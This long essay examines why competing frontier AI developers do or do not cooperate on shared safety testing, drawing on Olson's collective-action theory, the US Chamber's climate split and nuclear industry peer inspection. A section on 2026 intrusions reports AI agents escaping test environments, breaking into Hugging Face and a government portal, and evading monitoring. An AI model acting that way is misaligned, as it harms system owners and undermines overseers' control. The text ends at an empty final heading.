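# Coalitions of Frontier AI Developers: Shared Safety Testing and the Issues They Take Up

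## Frontier AI developers, their joint bodies and shared safety testing

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. They compete for customers, engineers and computing power, but they also cooperate. Several of them run a joint technical body, they warn one another about threats, and two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, have tested each other's models for weaknesses. A coalition is any lasting arrangement through which competing firms act together, whether a formal body with staff or an agreement between two companies. Most of this cooperation has required the developers to give up little. It is less clear whether they would also test together if it meant revealing a trade secret, losing weeks before a launch, exposing a damaging finding or giving up the right to decide alone when a product ships. Sceptics say that such coalitions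 test together only where their members' commercial interests already align.

### The developers and what they sell

The American companies at or near the frontier in late 2026 are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through its laboratory Google DeepMind), Meta and xAI. Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX owns xAI, which sometimes appears on official lists as SpaceX. The five companies do not all earn money in the same way.

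OpenAI and Anthropic earn their income mainly by selling access to closed models, whose trained parameters they keep private. Individuals pay a subscription for ChatGPT or Claude, and businesses pay by use through an API, a programming interface that lets their software send requests to the model. For both companies, a delayed model delays income. Google sells its Gemini models in the same way but also has income from search advertising and a cloud business. Meta relies on advertising and has released many of its models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, as have Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. Microsoft and Amazon rent out data centres and sell other companies' models alongside their own. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone in the field, so its income depends more on the total volume of AI work than on whose model is best.

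The same rule can affect these companies very differently. In November 2026, a panel of experts convened by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended that developers of large AI systems demonstrate that they can shut down their models in an emergency, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). A company can shut down a model that runs on servers it controls, but if it has published the model's parameters, it cannot shut down the copies on other people's machines.

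A company's business alone does not predict its position, though. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that in September the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for slower improvement of AI models. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued that developers already had strong reasons to move at a safe pace, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed new regulation. Most sellers of closed models supported Amodei's call, but Google and Meta took different positions even though both earn much of their money from advertising.

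### Four kinds of joint body

A technical forum brings the members' specialists together to write guidance and exchange information. The main example is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Agreement is fairly easy in such a body because it can publish a good paper without every member changing what it does.

A lobbying association asks legislators for the laws its members want, or opposes the ones they don't. It has to take a position, which tends to be the weakest one that every member can accept. A member that wants something else can go to the legislature by itself. In September 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, was in Washington to back a federal framework from House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). In practice,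 forums and lobbies are not clearly distinct. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists comments to government agencies and testimony to a House subcommittee in June 2026 alongside the technical papers.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to launch a standards body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 and without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Meta and many open-weight developers would probably fall outside its first round of assessments, 李 wrote for a Chinese financial news site in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*.

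A contract between two firms requires no staff and no common position on other issues. Because only two companies have to agree, they can make stronger commitments than a large membership would accept, and a court can enforce them. However, the contract doesn't cover other developers, including those whose models may be riskier.

### Forms of shared testing, from cheap to costly

In shared safety testing, rival developers share methods, results, access to models or a tester as part of testing models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Its forms differ mostly in what each developer has to hand over.

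| Form | What the rivals share | What a developer gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Common methods | Written procedures for designing and running tests | Staff time and a little know-how |
| Common ratings | One scale for how serious a finding is | The freedom to describe its own results in its own terms |
| Exchanged results | Findings about weaknesses and attacks | Secrets about its safeguards, and its reputation if the findings leak |
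| Cross-testing of released models | Access to models already on sale | Control over who finds its faults, and some reputation |
| Cross-testing before release | Access to models still in preparation | Secrets about the next product, and time before launch |
| A common tester that can delay a release | The decision on when a model ships | The freedom to release |

Much of what the Frontier Model Forum has published concerns methods and ratings, including early best practices for safety evaluations (July 2024), a taxonomy of tests for biological risks (December 2024), and a set of reporting tiers for such tests (March 2025). A developer can help write such papers without revealing its own test results. Companies outside the Forum can read them for free and benefit without sharing the work, which is known as free riding. Members have little reason to mind, because contributing requires little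 of them.

Exchanging results is more sensitive, because a useful report on a broken safeguard reveals where it fails. In March 2025, the Forum announced an information-sharing agreement. Antitrust law is also a concern because it limits what competitors may agree to do together. Amodei has asked for a narrow waiver so that developers can coordinate on safety standards, while Lehane has said that OpenAI sees no need for one.

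Cross-testing, in which one developer tests another's models, has happened at least once. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025 and made the weaknesses public, according to *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, a report by the South Korean broadcaster SBS. Early in 2026 they discussed a legally binding contract for more cross-testing. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that they were close to agreement, but it is unclear whether they ever concluded it. Each company would have received API access to the other's commercial models and promised to keep none of the other's data. The draft excluded unreleased models, according to Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*.

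That exclusion limits what each company gives up by taking part. Any paying customer can already send prompts to a commercial model, so a rival with the same access learns few secrets. The promise about data probably addresses a narrower concern, distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of another company's model and so copies some of its abilities cheaply. The remaining risk is to reputation, and it is the same for both companies.

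A company that tests a competitor's model before release would learn what the next product can do and roughly when it will arrive, and any serious finding could delay the launch, to the tester's benefit. Musk nevertheless proposed on 15 September 2026 that competing laboratories review one another's models before release. One advantage is that a competitor does not depend on the developer for future work, whereas auditors often do. Rif Saurous, of the testing non-profit METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. But two companies that test each other can go easy on each other, each expecting the same in return.

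A common tester with power to delay releases would take the most commercially important decision, when to release a model, away from developers. The planned SAFA is not yet such a tester, and in September its working group was still debating whether it should run its own tests, 李 reported. California's panel would give state officials a related power, to order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system.

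### Testing by governments and other outsiders

Several rivals already submit models to the same government testers, so a common tester of a weaker sort exists. Participation is voluntary.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within the Commerce Department, announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five developers, not including Meta. It had already renegotiated the two older agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's notice, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards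 or none, so that testers can measure what a model can do when it does not refuse.

Little about this testing becomes public. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that asks developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The testing framework that followed was still confidential in September, and neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A developer can therefore submit a model without its rivals learning what the testers found, which makes the arrangement easy to join but leaves the rivals with no findings to act on.

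CAISI is also small. In November the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. By then it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the administration could soften findings in deference to the industry.

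The British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), was set up by the government in 2023 and tests models before release under voluntary agreements with the major developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its access turned out to depend on the US government. Fladgate says Anthropic decided not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to AISI, but the US government may have played a larger part than this suggests. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* cites earlier reporting that the administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back until US authorities judged them secure. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes a letter in which AISI said only that no organisation outside the US had access to the model. On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation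 of models. He named Google's Gemini 4 Argon but gave no complete list, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

Private third-party evaluators work largely on the developers' terms, since the companies can limit their access or do without their evaluations altogether. The tests are also immature. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of human control over AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to get results that generalize much beyond the settings of the test. So a developer that submits to outside testing accepts some risk to its reputation in return for results of uncertain value.

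### The intrusions of 2026

During 2026, several developers disclosed that their AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human direction, had entered computer systems without permission. The best-known case came in July, when unreleased OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. SBS reported that the episode lasted four days and that the agents also got into OpenAI's own systems.

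Similar failures have occurred at several developers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed outside systems without authorisation. Meta also reported an incident in testing, and Fladgate adds Google to the developers that confirmed containment failures. On 23 September, Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into his country's Medicare statistics portal in June. Within days, OpenAI disclosed further cases at US federal agencies. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, but these range from bypassed guardrails to evaded monitoring, so the total is a poor guide to how many caused harm.

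The incidents changed developers' incentives for joint testing. When a model's faults affected only the company that built it, rivals had no pressing reason to care, but after July the consequences reached the whole field. Amodei cited the Hugging Face intrusion in his call for a slower pace, and Newsom convened his panel after the attacks by AI agents. The panel's proposals would bind developers generally. They include cutting the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and having the state assign auditors. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that six companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord in September, including Meta and Nvidia, agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026.

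The same events made candour riskier for developers. In the week that the California panel reported, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for the attacks by its agents. A rival's written finding that a model tends to leave its test environment, which would have been embarrassing in 2025, could become evidence in a case like this one.

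## Why industry associations take up some issues and avoid others

A developer that tests a model thoroughly before release protects itself from an accident. It also protects its rivals, who would face the same public anger and new laws. The developer pays for the whole test but receives only part of the benefit. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1960s, mostly in trade associations, unions and farm groups. Political scientists have also studied which issues an association takes up once it exists.

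### Free riding and the size of the group

People with a common interest often fail to pursue it, even when they are all rational and agree on the goal. *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) traces this failure to collective goods, which are benefits that no member of a group can withhold from the others. If an industry wins a tariff on imports, every firm can charge more, including those that paid nothing towards the lobbying, so each firm does best if the others pay. *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example in which everyone gains from cleaner air if each driver pays a bit extra for a car that pollutes less.

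Suppose a collective good is worth V to the whole group and costs C, and one member receives a share F of the value. That member will pay for the good alone if F × V is larger than C. Take a tax exemption that is worth 100 to an industry and costs 30 to win. A firm that receives 40 per cent of the benefit gains 40 and will pay for the campaign by itself. If five firms receive 20 per cent each, each gains 20 and none will pay for it alone.

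Even a dominant firm pays for less of a shared good than would be best for the group. It stops when its own share of the next unit's benefit equals that unit's cost (F × dV/dT = dC/dT, where F is the firm's share of the group's benefit V, C is the cost, and T is the amount of the good). The group would gain from continuing until the full benefit of the next unit equals its cost. Smaller firms have no reason to make up the difference, because they already benefit from what the large firm has paid for. Olson called this a tendency towards "exploitation" of the great by the small.

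A group is "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from a collective good to provide it alone, and such a group will probably get the good. A "latent" group has so many members that nobody notices whether any one of them contributes. It gets nothing unless someone coerces the members or offers them selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether the individual member contributes. The American Medical Association, for example, offered doctors technical journals and help with malpractice suits, and Olson considered its political power a by-product of those services. Streeck et al. (2002), in *Interest group organization*, also count ideological approval as a selective incentive.

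The five American frontier developers seem to form what the theory calls an intermediate group. Probably none of them would pay for the whole industry's safety work, but they are few enough that each can notice what the others do. Such a group may or may not get the collective good, and it never does so without some coordination. Ostrom noted that the argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis", but that label fits only large groups.

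Most trade associations are also small. Of the 421 that one directory listed in the American metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members. Olson used such figures to explain why a single industry often wins a tariff or tax loophole at the expense of millions of consumers, while business as a whole, which is a latent group, does much worse on broad national questions. His direct evidence that small groups act better is weaker. He cited John James's finding that, in a large bank, subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members and those that took none averaged 14. A bank's subgroups do not compete for customers, so they are only loosely comparable to rival firms.

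Olson deliberately left disagreement out of his theory, assuming that all members wanted the same thing, to show that a group can fail even then. In a real association, some firms support the goal but will not pay for it, and others would pay for some goals but oppose this one. Journals and discounts can persuade the first group to pay, but they are much less effective with firms that expect the association's success to harm them.

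### What unites members and what divides them

Business associations have internal conflicts of interest from the start. Members that make the same product compete for the same customers, and when members make different products, some buy from others and quarrel over prices. The Organization of Business Interests project examined how associations cope with these conflicts. *Interest Associations and Economic Growth* (Unger and Van Waarden, 1999) reports that the political scientists Philippe Schmitter and Wolfgang Streeck set out the project's research design in 1981, and that the project produced data on 352 associations as well as case studies of countries and sectors.

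In Schmitter and Streeck's account, an association depends on two groups. Its members supply money and expect services and a voice in return, a pressure called the "logic of membership". Government agencies and labour unions supply recognition, access and concessions, but they want a partner that can make its members keep a bargain. This second pressure is the "logic of influence". Staff can keep the dues coming in by repeating what members want to hear, but then they have little to offer an official who needs a compromise. When they do compromise, members may regard them as the government's agents.

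Technical guidance requires little of members and is useful to officials, so it suits both. Rules that bind members appeal more to officials than to the members who would have to obey them. *Are EU Business Associations Governable?* (Greenwood and Webster, 2000) defined governability as an association's ability to unify its members' interests and make them comply with its goals, and found that associations differ widely in it.

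*American Business and Political Power* (Smith, 2000) examines the issues on which American business unites, covering more than 2,000 proposals before Congress between 1953 and 1996. Smith used the positions of the US Chamber of Commerce, a federation that spans most industries, as his sign of unity, because the Chamber generally tries to avoid subjects that split its members. The unifying issues included tax rates, air pollution and product liability. These also drew the most media attention, and business lost on them unless it had public backing. An association that chooses issues its members agree on therefore tends to end up in the most public fights.

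For *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) followed a random sample of 98 subjects of Washington lobbying from 1999 to 2002. They used 20,000 lobbying reports and more than 300 interviews with lobbyists, officials and congressional staff, according to AlterNet's *In-Depth Study Shows that the Primary Effect of Lobbyists Is to Block*. Little changed on most issues in those four years, and a Cato Institute review notes that groups defending existing policy often did not need to mobilise. In a conference paper on the same sample, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2006) reported that supporters of existing policy did far less than those who challenged it.

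The random sample makes these results more trustworthy than studies of a few famous policy disputes, though they cover only the US federal government over a short period. They also mean that an association's silence has a political effect. If members disagree about a proposed law and the association stays out, the members who oppose it usually get what they want, while its supporters have to do the work of changing existing policy.

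Lobbying is also concentrated on a small share of issues. Baumgartner and Leech found that the top 5 per cent of issues accounted for more than 45 per cent of lobbying and the bottom half for less than 3 per cent. On a neglected issue, legislators may hear from only one or two firms with a strong interest, regardless of their association's position.

Who steers the association also matters. Evidence that Olson collected, mostly from the 1940s and 1950s, suggests that a few large members do. In almost half of trade associations, a handful of members paid nearly 50 per cent of the cost. At the National Association of Manufacturers, about 5 per cent of members contributed about half the money, and less than 1 per cent had held 63 per cent of all directorships. These figures show who paid and who sat on the board, but not that the large members overrode the rest on any particular question.

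Official positions can also mislead outsiders. Swenson, a political scientist at Yale University, studied the 1965 passage of Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. He found that scholars had inferred businesses' views from the opposition of national business organisations and had discounted evidence that some businesses favoured reform.

The position a divided association takes depends on its voting rules and on where its money comes from. If every member can block a decision, the association can be expected to settle on the weakest position they all share. If its staff depend on a few large funders, it may adopt a strong position that many members dislike.

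### The US Chamber of Commerce and climate policy

In 2009 the US Chamber of Commerce had about 300,000 direct members and claimed to speak for many more businesses through local chambers. It opposed the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. The House of Representatives passed the bill that June by 219 votes to 212. In August the Chamber also pressed the Environmental Protection Agency for a public hearing on the evidence that greenhouse gases endanger human health. William Kovacs, a Chamber official, compared the proposed hearing to the Scopes trial of 1925, in which Tennessee prosecuted a teacher for teaching evolution.

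Several large members objected publicly. The Californian utility PG&E announced on 22 September that it was leaving, and PNM Resources, a utility in New Mexico, followed within days. Exelon, which ran the largest fleet of nuclear power stations in the country, said on 28 September that it would not renew its membership. Nike gave up its seat on the Chamber's board but stayed a member. Apple resigned on 5 October, saying that it supported limits on emissions and the Chamber was working against them.

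A split like this can end in four ways:

- **Silence.** The association drops the subject. The Chamber could have done this, and Smith's method assumes that it normally does. As Washington's record of inertia suggests, silence would have helped the opponents of the bill.
- **A vague position.** The association issues a statement that nearly every member can sign. The Chamber's president, Thomas Donohue, said that it supported federal climate legislation and an international agreement, while it fought the one bill that had passed a chamber of Congress.
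- **Exit.** The members who object leave. Their departure may embarrass the association, but it also removes the people who were arguing for a change from inside.
- **Capture by the most intense members.** Coal producers and heavy users of energy stood to lose a great deal from a price on carbon, while for a bank or a retailer it was a minor matter. The firms with most at stake have the strongest reasons to sit on the relevant committee and to threaten to leave if they lose.

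The Chamber offered a vague statement of principle, firmly opposed action in practice, and accepted that some members would leave. It is less clear whether a minority had captured it. Nike's complaint that the Chamber had not represented the range of views on its own board suggests capture, but the great majority of members stayed. They may have agreed with the Chamber, cared little about climate policy, or valued its work on taxes and lawsuits too much to leave over one issue.

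The companies that left had equally mixed motives. Exelon stood to gain from the bill, because a carbon price would have raised the costs of coal-burning competitors and barely affected its nuclear plants. PG&E also burned little coal. This explanation doesn't fit PNM Resources well, since it owned a large part of a coal-fired power station. Apple had few emissions of its own, a brand to protect and the climate campaigner Al Gore on its board, so its decision is consistent with both commercial interest and conviction.

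The Senate never passed the bill. The Chamber endorsed a market-based approach to reducing emissions only in January 2021, more than eleven years after the resignations. Smith listed air pollution among the issues that unite business, but climate policy divided it because by 2009 the companies' technologies differed enough that the same rule would hurt some and help others. An issue that united an association's members can therefore come to divide them, even if the association itself doesn't change.

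### A worked example with three developers

Suppose three developers are each about to release a model. A safety test costs 12 and prevents expected losses of 10 to the developer that runs it and 6 to each rival, because an accident at one company turns customers and legislators against all three.

A test costs a developer 12 and saves it 10, so none of the three companies tests on its own. But each test also saves each of the two rivals 6, for a total saving of 22. If all three test, each saves 10 from its own test and 12 from its rivals' tests, and spends 12, so each is 10 better off.

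| How many developers test | Gain to each that tests | Gain to each that does not |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 |
| One | −2 | 6 |
| Two | 4 | 12 |
| Three | 10 | – |

A developer gains 2 by skipping its own test, whatever its rivals do. It gets 12 instead of 10 if both rivals test, and 6 instead of 4 if only one does. If all three have signed an agreement to test, any penalty above 2 for skipping a test is enough to make them keep to it.

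However, a penalty binds only the companies that have signed. A developer that stays out while the other two test gets 12, but would get only 10 by joining. The three could agree that the deal takes effect only if everyone signs. Olson objected that, in large groups, this arrangement lets each member hold out for a bribe. Here the threat to cancel the deal is also weak, because two developers that go ahead without the third still gain 4 each. A more effective approach would be to offer signatories something worth more than 2 that outsiders do not get, such as reports about new attacks on models. This is a selective incentive, much like the doctors' journals.

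If one developer's cost rises to 25, perhaps because a delay is especially expensive for it, it refuses to join, because it would save only 22 if all three tested and so would lose 3. The other two still gain 4 each by testing, and a penalty just above 2 is still enough to keep them testing. The penalty on the third would have to exceed 15, the difference between what its own test costs and what that test saves it, and it has no reason to accept such a penalty.

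Its rivals also cannot pay it enough to agree. Its test is worth 6 to each of them, or 12 in total, and it would want at least 15. If the cost were 18, it would want only 8, and they could reach a deal.

The refusal looks efficient to the three companies, because the test costs 25 and saves them only 22. If an accident would also cost the public 5, the test would be worth 27, more than it costs, but the developers would still have no reason to arrange it among themselves. Only a law or a payment from outside would make the third developer test.

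The two cooperating developers might well ask for such a law. If it made all three test, each of the two would gain 10 instead of 4, while the third would go from gaining 12 to losing 3. One motive for this kind of lobbying is what Steven Salop and David Scheffman named "raising rivals' costs" in 1983, in which a firm supports a rule because it burdens competitors more than itself. In the example, though, the two developers each gain the extra 6 because their rival's model is safer, not counting any customers they win from it. Their support for the law therefore does not show whether they wanted safety or a weaker competitor.

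The example oversimplifies in several ways, including by having the developers decide only once. Taylor, in *Introduction to The Possibility of Cooperation*, contrasts Thomas Hobbes's treatment of cooperation, which is in effect a one-shot game, with David Hume's more dynamic treatment, in which people discount future benefits. Hume's treatment suits developers better because they release models repeatedly.

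Suppose that the others stop testing for good once a member cheats, and that each developer values the next round at a fraction d of the present one. In the three-company agreement, a loyal member receives 10 every round, worth 10/(1 − d), while a cheater receives 12 once and then nothing. Loyalty is worth more if d is above 1/6. In the two-company agreement, loyalty is worth 4/(1 − d) and cheating is worth 6, so d has to be above 1/3. Repeated rounds can therefore replace a formal penalty, though members of the smaller coalition must value future rounds more. This works only if members notice when someone cheats, and outsiders can hardly tell a careless test from a thorough one.

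The figure of 6 for each rival is also uncertain. An accident at one company may damage trust in the whole industry, but it may also send customers to its competitors. If these effects nearly cancelled out and a test were worth only 1 to each rival, members would gain nothing even from the full agreement, since 10 + 1 + 1 − 12 = 0. The example also ignores the secrets that a shared test may reveal, and it assumes that the companies know in advance how much an accident would cost them.

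### Commercial interests and other motives

Commercial interests include liability as well as immediate sales. Liability makes a company pay for more of the harm it causes, which raises the value of its own test. If liability raised that value from 10 to 13 in the example, each developer would test even without an agreement. But liability can also discourage rivals from sharing results, since written findings may become evidence in court.

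A company's reputation depends partly on that of its industry. When customers cannot tell careful companies from careless ones, each company has a reason to care about its rivals' conduct. Once customers can tell them apart, a careful company has less reason to help the others improve and may prefer to advertise the difference.

Fear of regulation gives competitors another shared reason to act, since a convincing joint programme may persuade legislators that a strict law is unnecessary. Every firm benefits, including those that did nothing, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. Even so, nuclear operators and chemical manufacturers set up self-regulation after disasters made stricter rules likely.

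Companies may also act for reasons other than profit, such as pressure from staff. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on a Pentagon project that analysed drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Executives may accept lower profits because they believe a technology is dangerous. Olson allowed that a moral code could work as a selective incentive, because only those who shirk feel guilty. He chose not to use it as an explanation, partly because nobody can prove why another person acted, and partly because he thought he had enough other explanations for the groups he studied, most of which openly sought gains for themselves. His argument therefore leaves open how often conviction matters.

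Commercial interests overlap with staff pressure and conviction. If engineers resign over safety, for example, the company has to spend money replacing them. Anyone testing whether coalitions follow commercial interests therefore has to decide beforehand which interests count as commercial. A workable rule is to count an interest as commercial if it affects sales, costs, legal exposure or expected regulation, and to record staff pressure and conviction separately even if they later cost money.

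### Three versions of the claim

The claim that coalitions act only where their members' commercial interests align has three versions.

The claim that companies take part out of self-interest is true by definition if taking part is itself treated as proof of an interest. A company that delayed a launch must have wanted a better reputation, and one that published an embarrassing result must have wanted its customers' trust. No event could count against the claim, so it cannot help anyone predict which tests developers will share. Olson saw the same danger in his own theory about the weakness of large groups. He could have made it impossible to refute by defining every group that provides itself with a collective good as "small", but he treated it as a factual claim that might have exceptions.

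This reading can be tested because it implies that coalitions never take joint action that leaves their members worse off in the short run. One clear case of rivals jointly delaying releases, or publishing findings that lost them customers, would refute it, provided that no law required the action and no larger gain followed within a period fixed in advance, such as six months. The loss would have to be more than trivial. Postponing a model that was not ready would not count, because the company gives up little, and neither would writing a joint paper, though it uses some staff time.

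Such a case would not show that the members were unselfish. In the worked example, each developer pays 12 now, and the accidents that the tests prevent might have happened years later. An agreement among the three would refute the short-run claim even though each cared only about its own money.

On the comparative reading, rivals cooperate less often on tests that are more burdensome. This is a tendency, so one case of cooperation on a burdensome test would not refute it. To check it, one would rank the forms of shared testing by how burdensome they are and count, for each, how often rivals could have cooperated and how often they did. The claim would be wrong if rivals shared unreleased models about as readily as written methods, or if, among tests with similar benefits, they cooperated on the more burdensome ones at least as often as on the others.

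It is hard to tell from a count of arrangements whether developers cooperate less when the burden is greater. There are few frontier developers, and companies are most likely to keep their most sensitive arrangements secret, so burdensome cooperation may look rarer than it is. More burdensome tests may also bring larger benefits, which would hide the effect of the burden.

In the worked example, if a test cost less than 10, each developer would run it without a coalition. Between 10 and 22, an agreement can lead developers to run a test they would otherwise skip. Above 22, the companies as a group are better off without the test. A joint announcement about a test that every member already runs is therefore weak evidence of cooperation, however many companies sign it.

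## Peer inspection in nuclear power and self-regulation in chemicals

Two American industries have each tried to police their own safety after an accident at one company damaged the whole industry's reputation. Nuclear utilities let engineers from other utilities inspect and grade their plants, while chemical manufacturers adopted a common code and graded themselves. The nuclear scheme has had much more influence over its members, but in its hardest test it got results only after a federal regulator had closed the plant involved. Before the chemical scheme required outside checks, it does not seem to have made its members cut pollution faster than other firms.

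### How a nuclear plant evaluation works

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission investigated, and its work helped persuade the utilities to found the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year, according to a chapter INPO contributed to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). The NRC (Nuclear Regulatory Commission) is the federal agency that licenses reactors. Every American nuclear utility belongs to INPO, and members' dues provide most of its budget of about $110 million a year. It has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan from the industry, according to Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*.

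INPO writes its standards with its members and sets them above what federal rules require. A team visits each plant roughly every two years. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes teams of 15 to 20 people, including reactor operators from other utilities and an executive adviser from the industry. INPO has since begun alternating full peer reviews, which usually involve 18 to 25 people, with shorter visits by teams of four, or more if the plant is doing badly. The visitors watch operators handle simulated emergencies, follow maintenance work and, if the timing allows, observe a refuelling or a start-up. They also judge whether managers and staff put safety ahead of output.

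At the end of the inspection, the team meets the utility's chief executive and rates the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (safety margin substantially reduced). INPO began giving chief executives these private assessments after a 1983 workshop, partly because the executives wanted to know how their plants compared. The team often adds subjective comments about problems that have not yet affected the plant's results. The utility has to answer the written report with specific corrections, which the next team checks.

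Members may not pass the reports outside the company or use what they learn for commercial advantage, and they try to keep INPO's documents out of lawsuits. If a utility ignores INPO, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the utility's chief executive and then to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the utility's membership. By 2007 it had never done so, but it warned that suspension would make it harder for a utility to get insurance.

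Most members also belong to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer, and have instructed INPO to show NEIL their evaluation reports. NEIL checks them for anything that might affect whether it can insure a plant. A utility that dislikes NEIL's view has few alternatives, because NEIL provides essentially all property insurance for American nuclear utilities, according to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024).

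The NRC does its own inspections and can order a plant to close. It does not automatically receive INPO's ratings. If a visiting team finds something the law requires a utility to report, INPO tells the utility's managers first. If they do not report it, INPO has to make sure the NRC finds out.

### The Peach Bottom shutdown

Some industry leaders have argued that INPO does not depend on the threat of government action. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributed INPO's success to highly critical private reviews and top executives' participation, rather than to federal authority or penalties. Michael Morris, then chairman of the utility American Electric Power, called the involvement of chief executives "the key to the success of INPO".

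Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company, casts doubt on this view. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent a committee of the company's board a history of INPO's dealings with the plant. The company's president, John Austin (1988), forwarded the history to the NRC.

In December 1984 INPO's evaluators found clear evidence of declining performance and told the company's chief executive and chief operating officer. They returned after a year, sooner than normal, and gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", and in April 1986 he met both executives privately after an error with the reactor's control rods. The NRC was also complaining about the plant's management. In October 1986 INPO found some improvement and raised the rating to 4.

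Five months later, on 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on shift. INPO's teams had not uncovered this. Six General Electric engineers hired to make the operators more professional went to the NRC after complaining to management without success. In later interviews, witnesses described video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) also blamed managers for failing to identify and correct the problem.

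INPO had identified weak management more than two years before the shutdown, but it could not get the company to fix it. The chief executive had heard the criticism in person several times, which suggests his involvement was not enough.

INPO had more effect after the shutdown. In September 1987 it returned the plant to category 5. In his January letter, Pate told the board committee that the company had punished operators but apparently nobody at headquarters, and he asked for copies to be sent to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the head of the NRC. Austin told the NRC that the letter contained no new substantive issues, but he resigned on 3 February, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. Philadelphia Electric Company's *PE Elects President and Top Nuclear Officer* (1988) announced a new president, Joseph Paquette, and a new head of nuclear operations from 14 March. Paquette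 was also chairman and chief executive by the time he briefed the NRC on restarting the plant.

The NRC allowed the restart in April 1989. By then the shutdown had cost the company about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The shutdown also put pressure on the board, so Pate's letter doesn't fully explain the change of leadership. But his private warnings had achieved little for more than two years, and the president left within weeks of the letter, which was also meant for the insurer and the regulator.

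The industry as a whole improved. In the early 1980s a typical plant ran at 63 per cent of capacity and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant ran at more than 91 per cent, and most plants had no such shutdowns. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), based on well over a hundred interviews, presents the change as a surprising success for self-regulation. However, every operator was a member of INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020) credits a strong NRC as well as INPO. Utilities also had a commercial reason to improve, because a plant that runs more of the time earns more.

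The scheme also did not prevent every serious lapse. In 2002 INPO warned its members about damage to the reactor vessel head at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which it blamed partly on a poor safety culture. Its teams then reviewed how every American plant had responded to the warning.

### Responsible Care and its members' pollution

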